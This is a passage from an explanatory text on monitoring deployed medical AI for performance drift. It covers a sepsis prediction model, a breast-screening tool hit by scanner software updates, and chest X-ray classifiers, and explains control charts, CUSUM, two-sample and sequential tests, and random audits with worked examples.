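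Of the 1,000 patients in the table's middle row, 70 would develop sepsis, and the model correctly flags 23 of them. If staff respond to every alert and early antibiotics prevent sepsis in nine of those 23, the record then shows 14 correct alerts out of 181, and 61 patients with sepsis instead of 70. Positive predictive value appears to be 8% instead of 13%, and sensitivity 23% instead of 33%.

This cannot explain the poor result at Michigan, because the earlier validation left out hospitalisations eligible for alerts, as Kamran and colleagues note.

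An alert can also lead doctors to act in ways that make it look correct. Sepsis-3, a common research definition, counts a patient as having sepsis if signs of organ damage appear around the time doctors suspect an infection. Researchers infer that suspicion from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient will meet the definition and the alert will be counted as correct.

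Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after four health systems adopted the second version, and found no significant change. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out the effect, because the rate would also stay level if alerts prevented some cases and added a similar number of doubtful ones.

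### Scores that repeat a doctor's suspicion

Timing can make the tool look more useful than it is, even when the labels are right. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10 a.m. and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the score rises above 6 at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 2 p.m. A standard evaluation counts this as a warning almost four hours ahead, though the doctor was already treating the patient.

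The first version was prone to this because it used antibiotics as an input. In developing it, Epic had also defined the start of sepsis as the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. So the model learned partly to predict what doctors were about to do or had just done.

Kamran and colleagues measured the effect using data from 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They evaluated the same model three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

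| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first relevant test or treatment order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, which covers the period when a warning would be most useful, the model did no better than chance. The shortage of data early in a stay might explain part of the fall. To check, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the Epic model's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The Epic model's decline was therefore probably due partly to the lack of data and partly to its reliance on doctors' decisions.

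### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Michigan Medicine turned its alerts back on at some point, and the first version triggered them until the hospital switched to the new one in November 2024.

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had adjusted the new version locally. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's range was still 0.80 to 0.90.

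Michigan had the lowest AUROC of the four. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, positive predictive value there was 13%, close to the 12% in the earlier validation. Sensitivity had risen from 33% to 60% and specificity was 83% both times, but sepsis was less common in the new study, at 4.1% of the encounters analysed. If sepsis had been as common as before, the formula above would give a positive predictive value of about 21%. This comparison is only approximate because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

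The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. The accuracy figures omit these patients, much as the eye-screening figures omit unreadable images. Counting them as missed would reduce the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42%.

Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, by storing its scores without showing them to staff, so no alert could affect treatment or labels. Across 198,494 encounters in 2024, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they included only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test often used when doctors suspect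 sepsis. Including only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures did not cause a similar drop.

Results for whole hospital stays are also a poor guide to how often staff will face a false alert. In the Boston-area study, which was also silent but used the version without local adjustment, Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every correct one when they counted each hospitalisation once. They found about 24 when they assessed the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts temporarily to spare their staff. In the study's simulation, muting for eight hours reduced the hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alert silenced a later, more useful one.

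The four health systems in the 2026 study could not run both versions silently side by side, because they depended on the alerts for patient care. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

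## Breast screening in Scotland: a scanner update triples the recall rate

After the X-ray machines in north-east Scotland received new software, a breast-screening tool flagged about three times as many women as before. Neither the women nor the tool appeared to have changed, whereas the surge in sepsis alerts in spring 2020 came with a change in the hospitals' patients.

The UK invites women aged 50 to 71 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two people read each mammogram. In the Grampian region, a third person decides when the two disagree, a step called arbitration. The recall rate is the share of screened women the service calls back for further tests. (In machine learning, "recall" instead means sensitivity.) About one in five recalled women has cancer, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than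 10 percent* (2026).

Mia, a tool from Kheiron Medical Technologies, gives each set of mammograms a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers from the University of Aberdeen, NHS Grampian and Kheiron ran it retrospectively on 55,916 screens from April 2016 to March 2019, so the results did not affect anyone's care.

At Kheiron's standard threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service recalled. Mia was still good at ranking women with cancer above women without it, with an AUROC of 0.95. The threshold was far too low for these machines, a Hologic model on which nobody had evaluated Mia before.

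### Finding the cause

Kheiron used a sample of the screens to set a local threshold of 0.2938. The recall rate fell, but when the researchers plotted it over time, they saw that it had jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each.

Every digital mammogram has a header, a block of text that records details such as the machine and its software version. The headers showed that each jump coincided with an update of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old version throughout.

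| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The human readers served as a control because they had read the same women's mammograms in the same months. If more of the women had developed cancer, the readers should have recalled more of them too. The staggered update dates also make a seasonal cause less likely, since it would have affected all the machines at once. The researchers used the first reader for comparison because the second could see the first's opinion. In a live service, this control works only if the reader forms an opinion before seeing the tool's.

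The recall rate of nearly 50% came from applying the standard threshold to past images from before and after the update. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, instead describes the case as an incident at a site already using the tool, where the update drove the recall rate to that level.

### Control charts and CUSUM

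A service using Mia could have caught the jump by plotting its recall rate on a control chart. The limits on such a chart are commonly set three standard errors above and below the usual rate, here 11%, where a standard error is the typical size of chance variation. The highest month before the update had 1,382 screens, which gives limits of 8.5% and 13.5%, and its rate of 13.2% falls within them. The lowest month after the update had 332 screens, which gives limits of 5.8% and 16.2%, and its rate of 23.8% is far above the upper limit.

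A monthly chart gives no answer until the month ends, whereas a CUSUM chart can give one after any screen. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces the method to work by Page in 1954. The user chooses a normal rate and a rate worth detecting, here 11% and 22%. After each screen, the chart adds the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 22% than at 11%:

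- if Mia recommends recall, ln(0.22 / 0.11) = 0.693
- if it does not, ln(0.78 / 0.89) = −0.132

Whenever the sum falls below zero, the chart resets it to zero. Without this floor, a long quiet period would build up a large negative sum that a real change would first have to cancel.

Suppose Mia recommends recall for the first, fourth and sixth of six women. Starting from zero, the sum goes to 0.69, 0.56, 0.43, 1.12, 0.99 and 1.68. One recommendation raises the sum by about as much as five screens without one lower it, so the sum tends to rise when the recall rate is above 16% and to fall when it is below. At a recall rate of 11%, the sum falls by an average of 0.041 per screen, and at 30%, a typical rate after the update, it rises by an average of 0.116.

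At a rate of 30%, the sum therefore takes about 8 / 0.116, or 69, screens to reach an alarm limit of 8. A standard approximation for the average number of screens between false alarms is (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.041, where h is the alarm limit. For h = 8, this gives about 72,000 screens. The sum usually jumps past the limit instead of landing on it, and correcting for this raises the figure to about 98,000. The table uses the formula without this correction and Grampian's pace of about 1,550 screens a month.

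| Alarm limit | Screens to detect a 30% rate | Screens between false alarms | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 3,500 | 2 months |
| 8 | 69 | 72,000 | 4 years |
| 10 | 87 | 535,000 | 29 years |

Using a limit of 8 instead of 5 means waiting for 26 more screens, but it makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. This is a good trade-off here because the jump in the recall rate was so large.

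The false-alarm figures depend heavily on an accurate normal rate. If the true rate settles at 13.2%, the highest monthly value before the update, a chart with a limit of 8 gives a false alarm roughly every 5,000 to 6,000 screens, or every three or four months. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring clinical risk models for fairness, found a similar problem at one alarm limit, where all 27 false alarms came from 5 of 48 test runs. It does not recommend a standard limit, so each site would have to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, set the limit using its own stable data, and repeat this when its population changes.

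Each machine also needs its own chart. If one of four equally busy machines gets the update, the recall rate for the whole service rises only to about 16%, and a combined chart gives an alarm only after roughly 800 screens, or two weeks. A chart for that machine alone gives one after 69 of that machine's screens, or about five days. Using separate charts does not produce more false alarms overall, because each chart counts only its own machine's screens.

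A change in the women being screened can also raise the recall rate. In their chest X-ray study, Luis and colleagues estimated how often the AI normally reported each finding in patients of a given age and sex, then charted departures from that estimate. They used one chart to detect a doubling of the odds and another to detect a halving, and set the alarm limits by simulating 5,000 stable runs. Doubling the odds would raise an 11% recall rate to about 20%. The chart that detects a halving matters at least as much in cancer screening, because a drop in the recall rate may mean that the tool is missing cancers.

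Methods that compare windows of data tend to be worse than CUSUM at detecting small, gradual changes, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. Tests on the images themselves, which the next section covers, can detect a new kind of image even when the recall rate stays the same.

### What a steady recall rate can hide

Cancer is so rare in screening that a tool could miss many more cases without much effect on its recall rate. Among 10,000 women, about 80 have a cancer that screening would find. A tool with a recall rate of 13.0% and a sensitivity of 91.4% flags about 73 of them. If it found only half that number, its recall rate would fall to about 12.6%. That drop is less than half the usual chance variation in one month at Grampian.

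The recall rate can also stay level while the tool starts flagging different women, as happened with an update to Transpara, another commercial screening tool. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an old and a new version on the same 117,709 Norwegian screens. The share with the highest risk score, 10, rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but among the 737 cancers that screening had found, it rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. This update was an improvement, but the reverse change would miss 47 more of these cancers at that cut-off, while the share of all screens with the top score would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

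Even an accuracy total can stay almost the same while results for individual cancers change. Of 200 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a negative result, the old version gave 90 the top score and the new version gave it to 89, but 23 had moved up to the top score and 24 had moved down from it.

A service can look for such changes before a vendor's update goes live by running the old and new versions on cases with known outcomes. The UK has test sets of difficult mammograms for its annual assessment of human readers. When researchers ran two versions of Lunit INSIGHT MMG on 600 of these cases, the AUROC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, which was not a significant difference. But the images in a fixed test set come from older machines and software, so a good result doesn't show that the tool will work well on images from the next scanner update.

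Once a service knows which women had cancer, it can chart the tool's accuracy directly. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM in simulations to track a tool's performance in different groups of women, and detected lasting declines quickly with few false alarms. In practice, women who are not recalled have no biopsy, so a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening round, three years later. The recall rate is useful mainly because it is available sooner, and the Royal College of Radiologists suggests using such flag rates to detect drift between full audits.

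### A threshold for each software version

After discovering the update, Kheiron set two thresholds, 0.2712 for software version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The researchers tested both thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them.

| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, standard threshold | 48.3% | 98.3% | 1.4% |
| Mia, a threshold for each version | 13.0% | 91.4% | 4.7% |
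| First human reader | 5.4% | 86.1% | 10.7% |

Compared with the standard threshold, the new thresholds would have avoided 16,033 recalls and missed 21 more of the 303 cancers, which is about 760 fewer recalls for each extra cancer missed. The recall rate was still 13.0%, above the UK's limit of 9% for a service with two readers and arbitration, so Mia would still have needed human readers alongside it. The sensitivity figures include only cancers found by routine screening, which favours the human readers because they had chosen which women to test. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers.

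When an update shifts the scores but leaves the ranking of cases largely intact, recalibrating the tool by changing its threshold is better than redirecting cases, and the tool can keep all of them. If the update has damaged the ranking, no threshold can restore the tool's accuracy, and the cases have to go elsewhere until someone has retrained or replaced it. *The impact of updated imaging software* found both outcomes among models that diagnose breast cancer partly from an ultrasound measure of tissue stiffness. After an update to the ultrasound software, some models still performed well and others generalised poorly.

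Telling these situations apart requires labels, and so does choosing a threshold by its sensitivity. Kheiron's calibration sample included 200 confirmed cancers. Grampian found about eight cancers per 1,000 screens, so it would need 16 months to collect that many again. Too few cancers were available from after the update, so the researchers had to supply Kheiron with 35 more, which would take the whole service almost three months to find.

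### Correcting the scores automatically

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Kheiron, proposed a faster method in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. It needs no labels. After a scanner changes, the method converts each of the AI's new scores to the earlier score of the same rank. For example, if 13% of screens scored above 0.27 on the old software and 13% score above 0.43 on the new software, it converts a new score of 0.43 to 0.27. The old threshold can then stay in place.

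To simulate a software update, Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened the images from one machine. They assumed 250 screens a week and recalculated the correction from the previous two weeks' scores. This quickly restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. In a separate test, as few as 250 screens were enough for good results. One of Grampian's four main machines would take almost three weeks to produce that many.

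The method assumes that cancer is about as common as before and that the tool still ranks cases equally well. If more women did have cancer, the correction would lower their scores to match the old pattern, and the tool would miss some of the cancers. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction, so that a person can look for other causes. They also note that manufacturers would have to agree such automatic changes with regulators. Because the correction holds the recall rate steady by design, a control chart has to use the uncorrected scores.

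### Who reads the screens in the meantime

A service has to decide what to do with the affected screens until a new threshold is ready. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends suspending the tool temporarily when safety is at risk and testing it again before switching it back on. In Grampian, the machines were updated at different times, so only the updated machine's screens would have needed redirecting. They could have gone to a second human reader, as in routine screening.

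That fallback takes little staff time. One of the main machines handled about 390 screens a month, and a reading in Grampian usually takes 30 to 60 seconds. If Mia had been doing the second reading, people would have needed three to six and a half hours a month to take over that machine's screens.

Leaving Mia on at the old threshold might have taken even less time. If its recall rate rose from 11% to 30%, it would add about 74 flags a month, which one senior reader could arbitrate in under two and a half hours. As long as the ranking was intact, the higher scores would not have made Mia miss more cancers. But readers who dismiss many false flags may begin to dismiss correct ones too.

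An update that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because the tool could miss cancers without raising a flag for anyone to arbitrate. Screens taken after such an update should go to a second human reader immediately. Sending only those on which the tool is uncertain (a form of deferral covered in a later section) would be unsafe until the service knows how to interpret the new scores.

A service can also keep the tool running silently while it looks for a better threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, did this with Google's mammography tool at two London screening services in 2023. They had set its thresholds using data from 2016. The tool flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks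 the team raised the thresholds, relying mainly on the recall rate, and the tool then flagged 6.7% and 10%. No woman had unnecessary tests because of the original thresholds. The study included only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, too few to establish how the change affected sensitivity.

In the London results, recall rates varied so much from week to week, for both the tool and the human readers, that Kelly and colleagues considered drift hard to detect over short periods. The CUSUM figures above allow only for chance variation around a constant rate, so a real service would probably see more false alarms.

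### GEMINI: Mia in live use

The Grampian team then used a later version of Mia in routine screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this evaluation, called GEMINI, for 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. Human readers first made their usual decision without seeing Mia's result. When Mia flagged a woman for recall but the human readers had not, senior readers reviewed her case. They reviewed 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening found.

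The team also simulated a service in which Mia replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a woman needs no recall. Together with the extra review, this would have increased cancer detection by 10.4% and cut human readings by up to 31%, with almost the same recall rate. The simulation assumes that people would read just as well if they knew the AI was the second reader.

Because of the earlier findings, the service paused all changes to the mammography machines and their software during GEMINI. Kheiron had advised recalibrating Mia before the study, but the team lacked the time and approvals, so it used thresholds derived from the earlier data. Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the first study. With almost 11,000 women, that gap is about five standard errors, too large to be due to chance alone. De Vries and colleagues suggest two possible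 explanations: natural variation in recall rates, or another change of machine software before GEMINI began. The machines were by then running version 1.10, but the newer version of Mia could also have contributed.

An old coding error affected far more women. It ended the mammographers' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those otherwise eligible, never reached Mia. Comparing the number of mammograms taken each day with the number of scores returned would have revealed the missing images. A chart of Mia's recall rate could not have done so, because it includes only screens with a score.

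Two human readers still checked these women's mammograms as usual, and their recall and cancer detection rates were about the same as for the other women. But these women did not get the extra review, which found about one more cancer per 1,000 women in GEMINI. At that rate, and allowing for mammograms that Mia could not process, the review might have found four or five more cancers among them.

The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the national breast screening programme. A follow-up trial will test several AI tools on 660,000 women across the UK, according to the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* Pausing every scanner update at all the trial's sites until it ends would be much harder than it was in one region for seven months.

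## Chest X-rays: testing whether a stream of cases has changed

A two-sample test compares a recent window of cases with a reference window from an earlier period, and measures how likely a difference at least that large would be if nothing had changed. By contrast, a control chart follows one number, such as the recall rate, and an out-of-distribution detector checks one image at a time. The two-sample test needs no labels, so a hospital can run it as soon as the images arrive.

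In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried such tests on 239,235 chest X-rays. The X-rays came from 78,542 adults at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, between January 2016 and December 2020. The researchers monitored a neural network that gives a probability for each of 14 findings. They measured its accuracy against labels that software extracted from the radiologists' written reports.

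When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs went from uncommon to frequent, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. Radiologists could easily see both changes, but the tool's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed about the same. A two-sample test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

The steady AUROC shows that the tool still ranked patients about as well on the findings it was trained to detect, but not how it handled a new disease outside that set. Kore and colleagues also warn that a shift can affect the software that extracts labels, which could hide a real loss of accuracy. Averaging hides changes too. When they altered the mix of hospital sites, the averaged accuracy measures moved by less than 3%, while results for individual findings moved more.

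### From images to a p-value

As in out-of-distribution detection, the first step is to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers. Kore and colleagues used three such lists: 512 features from an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it), the tool's own 14 outputs, and the two combined.

The next step measures how far apart the two windows are. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this by comparing similarities between pairs of images:

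MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are images from the reference window, y and y′ are images from the recent one, and k measures how similar two images are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for very different ones. The user sets σ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If nothing has changed, images are about as similar across the windows as within them, and MMD² is close to zero.

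Suppose each image has a single feature and σ is 1. The reference images have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the recent ones 6, 7 and 8. Counting each image's similarity to itself, the average similarity is 0.63 within each window. It is 0.001 between the two windows, so MMD² is about 1.26.

Shuffling the images shows whether that is surprising. The test pools the six images, deals them into two new groups of three and recalculates MMD². The p-value is the share of all such arrangements that give a value at least as large as the original. Six images can form two groups of three in ten ways, and only the original arrangement reaches 1.26, so the p-value is 0.1. With three images per window, even a complete change cannot bring the p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05. With four per window, there are 35 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

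Larger windows have too many arrangements to try all of them. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, compared 200 reference X-rays with 200 others and shuffled the two sets together 999 times. If b shuffles gave a value at least as large as the original, the p-value was (1 + b) / 1,000.

### How many X-rays a test needs

To find out which changes a test can detect, Kore and colleagues created artificial shifts by drawing two samples of 4,000 X-rays and replacing 5% to 50% of one sample with X-rays from a single kind of patient. The test on images and outputs together was usually the most sensitive. The test on outputs alone was nearly as sensitive, which is useful because a hospital already has the outputs.

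Sensitivity varied greatly with the kind of patient. The combined test detected a change when 5% of cases were replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it did so only when 30% were replaced. Part of the reason may be that young adults made up only 6% of the patients, so a 5% replacement raises their share to almost 11%. Patients over 65 made up 62%, and the same replacement raises their share only to 64%. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the test was better at detecting extra inpatients, who were 57% of patients, than extra outpatients, who were 19%.

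Sample size mattered just as much. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, the p-value fell below 0.05 once men had replaced 40% of one sample, but with 500 it never fell below 0.1. The COVID-19 experiment also used samples of 500, so the pandemic must have changed the X-rays much more than a large influx of men would.

A simpler test shows the same effect. In the earlier pneumonia example, the tool flagged 18% of X-rays in winter and 11.6% in summer. The table gives the approximate chance that comparing two windows, with a 5% false-alarm rate, detects that fall or a smaller one.

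| X-rays in each window | Fall from 18% to 11.6% | Fall from 18% to 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 7% |
| 500 | 82% | 13% |
| 4,000 | Over 99% | 66% |

Trillium's dataset grew by about 4,000 X-rays a month, so Trillium would fill a window of that size in about a month. A small hospital might need many months, and the tool would keep reading the changed cases in the meantime.

A direct count detects a change much faster than an image test when the hospital already records what changed. If half the patients are men, replacing 40% of cases with X-rays of men raises their share to 70%. Counting patients by recorded sex would detect this about 80% of the time with 90 patients in each window. Image tests are therefore most useful for changes that the hospital doesn't record.

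### Changes that do not affect the answer

A test can correctly detect that the images have changed even when the tool works exactly as before. Badea and colleagues showed this with two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier's last step uses a fixed set of weights to turn 1,024 features into scores. If a score were simply feature 1 minus feature 2, adding 5 to both features would leave it unchanged. The team found a similar change for the real features and applied it to those of every X-ray. The scores changed only by rounding error. The MMD test on features raised an alarm in all six trials, and the test on scores raised none.

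They then altered the images in 30 ways, for example by adding blur, noise or brightness. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of the comparisons and the score test in 52%. But the feature test's result was a poor guide to how much the classifiers' Brier score rose (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true answer). The change in the average predicted probability was a better guide, with less than half the error of a guess based on the average harm from other alterations.

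That ranking reversed when harm was defined as a loss of AUROC. The change in average probability then did worse than the simple guess, and the feature test did best. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses what to monitor. The experiment used artificial changes, and both classifiers were weak even before these changes, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. In two newer networks, with AUROCs of about 0.77, features again changed without affecting the scores.

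Some detectable changes do harm performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a tool that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The tool's AUROC was lower on all the outside test sets, and the drift test reacted most strongly to images from another manufacturer's equipment.

Badea and colleagues recommend different responses to different alarms. If only the features have changed, staff should check the scanners, image processing and routing. They should send cases to people or roll the tool back only with further evidence from the outputs or labels, or under a rule the hospital set in advance. Otherwise a hospital could lose a working tool because of a change that doesn't affect the tool's answers.

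### Testing every week

Repeating a test adds false alarms, just as running many charts does. If a hospital runs an independent test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Kore and colleagues did not correct for this when they tracked p-values through the pandemic.

The hospital could divide the 5% by 52 and raise an alarm only when a p-value falls below 0.00096. But a test with 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001, so it would never raise an alarm. More shuffles would solve that problem, but the stricter cut-off would still make real changes harder to detect. The hospital would also have to choose the number of tests in advance.

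Sequential tests allow a check after every case. One kind works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Each new case gets a p-value, roughly the share of cases so far that are at least as unusual. If nothing has changed, that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and expects unusual cases could choose a bet that multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p after each case. An unusual case with p = 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1.

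Suppose the next five cases have these p-values:

| Case | p | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 3.92 |

The test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. If nothing has changed, the chance of an alarm is at most α, however long the test runs, because nobody can expect to profit from fair bets. If wealth reached 20 more than one time in 20, a gambler who stopped there would on average finish with more than the original 1 unit.

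If every new case fell in the more unusual half, the wealth from this bet would reach 20 after about 14 cases. But wealth usually shrinks while the stream is unchanged, because each result multiplies it and a loss outweighs a gain of the same percentage. After 100 ordinary cases it would typically be about 0.01, and the same change would then take about 35 cases to detect. Practical versions limit the losses by spreading the wealth over several bets, including one that stakes nothing.

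### Alarms for harmful changes

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) use this kind of bet but try to ignore harmless shifts. For example, a sepsis tool may do just as well when more young adults arrive, because it was built on data from many of them and their risk is easier to predict. The tool could fail if patients were much older than those it was built on. It could also fail if a new microbe was especially severe in children, even if the patients' ages stayed the same.

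WATCH runs two tests side by side. One checks only the inputs, and the main test measures how far the tool's predictions are from the true outcomes. When the inputs change, WATCH gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, and the main test then checks whether the errors are unusual for that mix of cases. An alarm from the input test alone suggests a harmless shift, and an alarm from the main test alone suggests a concept shift. Alarms from both suggest that the inputs have changed too much for the weighting to correct.

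On medical-expenditure data with a harmless shift, the standard betting test raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. For harmful concept shifts in three datasets, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%. An older method that tracks errors directly took 537 to 803 cases. A version of WATCH that uses a procedure similar to CUSUM detected these changes slightly sooner, but it guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms.

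The main test needs labels, so it can't raise an alarm until they arrive. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts where the first is likely to be wrong. The second model only has to separate cases with large errors from the rest reasonably well, not estimate the size of each error accurately. The method then monitors the share of cases that the second model marks as likely errors.

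In the original pneumonia table, the tool made 100 errors on 1,000 X-rays. Suppose the second model marked 90 of these X-rays, of which 72 were errors and 18 were false marks. Some months later, it marks 150 of 1,000 new X-rays. If at most 18 of these marks are false, the tool has made at least 132 errors, more than the original 100. The method raises an alarm once such an increase is too large to be due to chance.

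The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the number of false marks does not rise. If a new scanner makes the second model mark 60 more X-rays that the tool read correctly, the same calculation gives a false alarm. In tests with artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the second model's error estimates instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data with natural differences between states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

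A chest X-ray tool may be harder to monitor this way. Badea and colleagues trained second models for their two classifiers, but the second models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error, and the share of marked cases predicted harm no better than the simple guess. They caution that models this weak are not a fair test of the method.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

When accuracy has probably fallen, it helps to know by how much. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one way to estimate this, which is to reweight old results. Suppose a tool was 95% accurate for patients under 65 and 85% accurate for those 65 and over. If 30% of the test patients were in the older group, its overall accuracy was 92%. If 60% of current patients are in that group, the estimate falls to 89%. This estimate is correct only if the tool's accuracy within each age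 group hasn't changed.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate on the tool's own outputs. It takes 12 signals from each output, such as the highest probability and the gap between the top two classes. A simple model, fitted on labelled data, converts these signals into a probability that the answer is correct. The method then compares the average probability for the labelled test cases with the average for the new unlabelled cases.

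The comparison starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than an allowed margin. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data give strong evidence against this, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". A hospital with too few cases therefore gets an "inconclusive" result, which is safer than treating the absence of an alarm as proof that the tool works. In tests on satellite images, the filter approved none of the roughly 8,400 comparisons in which accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points.

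But the filter works only if its probabilities remain accurate on the new data. Suppose a tool's accuracy is 90% on the test cases and 80% on the new cases, and the filter estimates the first figure correctly but puts the second at 89%. If the allowed drop is three points, the filter could approve the tool even though its accuracy has fallen by ten. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from the new setting to measure this error. Here the sample would show that the filter overestimates accuracy by nine points, so it should require an estimate of at least 96% before approving the tool.

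Improving the method cannot remove the need for such an assumption, because a concept shift can change the right label without changing the image. If the images and the tool's outputs were identical before and after the shift, any estimate based only on them would not change even if the tool had become wrong far more often, so detecting the increase in errors would require labels.

Labels from routine care can also be misleading. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines intensive-care outcomes that are known only for patients whose doctors ordered a particular blood test, usually within 24 hours. Doctors do not choose those patients at random, so a tool's accuracy on them may differ from its accuracy on other patients.

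### Reading a random sample

A random audit avoids this selection because experts read a sample of cases chosen by chance, regardless of the tool's answer or how ordinary the case looks. The audit requires no assumption about how the data have changed, but it takes expert time.

If the tool's error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if experts find no errors in 300 cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If they find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

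Random audits matter most for tools that report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. UK radiation rules currently require a person to sign off every report, but one such tool, made by Oxipit, has European approval. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites studies in which tools set up for this purpose had a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity of 28% to 67%.

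When disease is rare, even a poor tool can have an error rate of only 1% among the X-rays it classifies as normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease. The table assumes a specificity of 50%.
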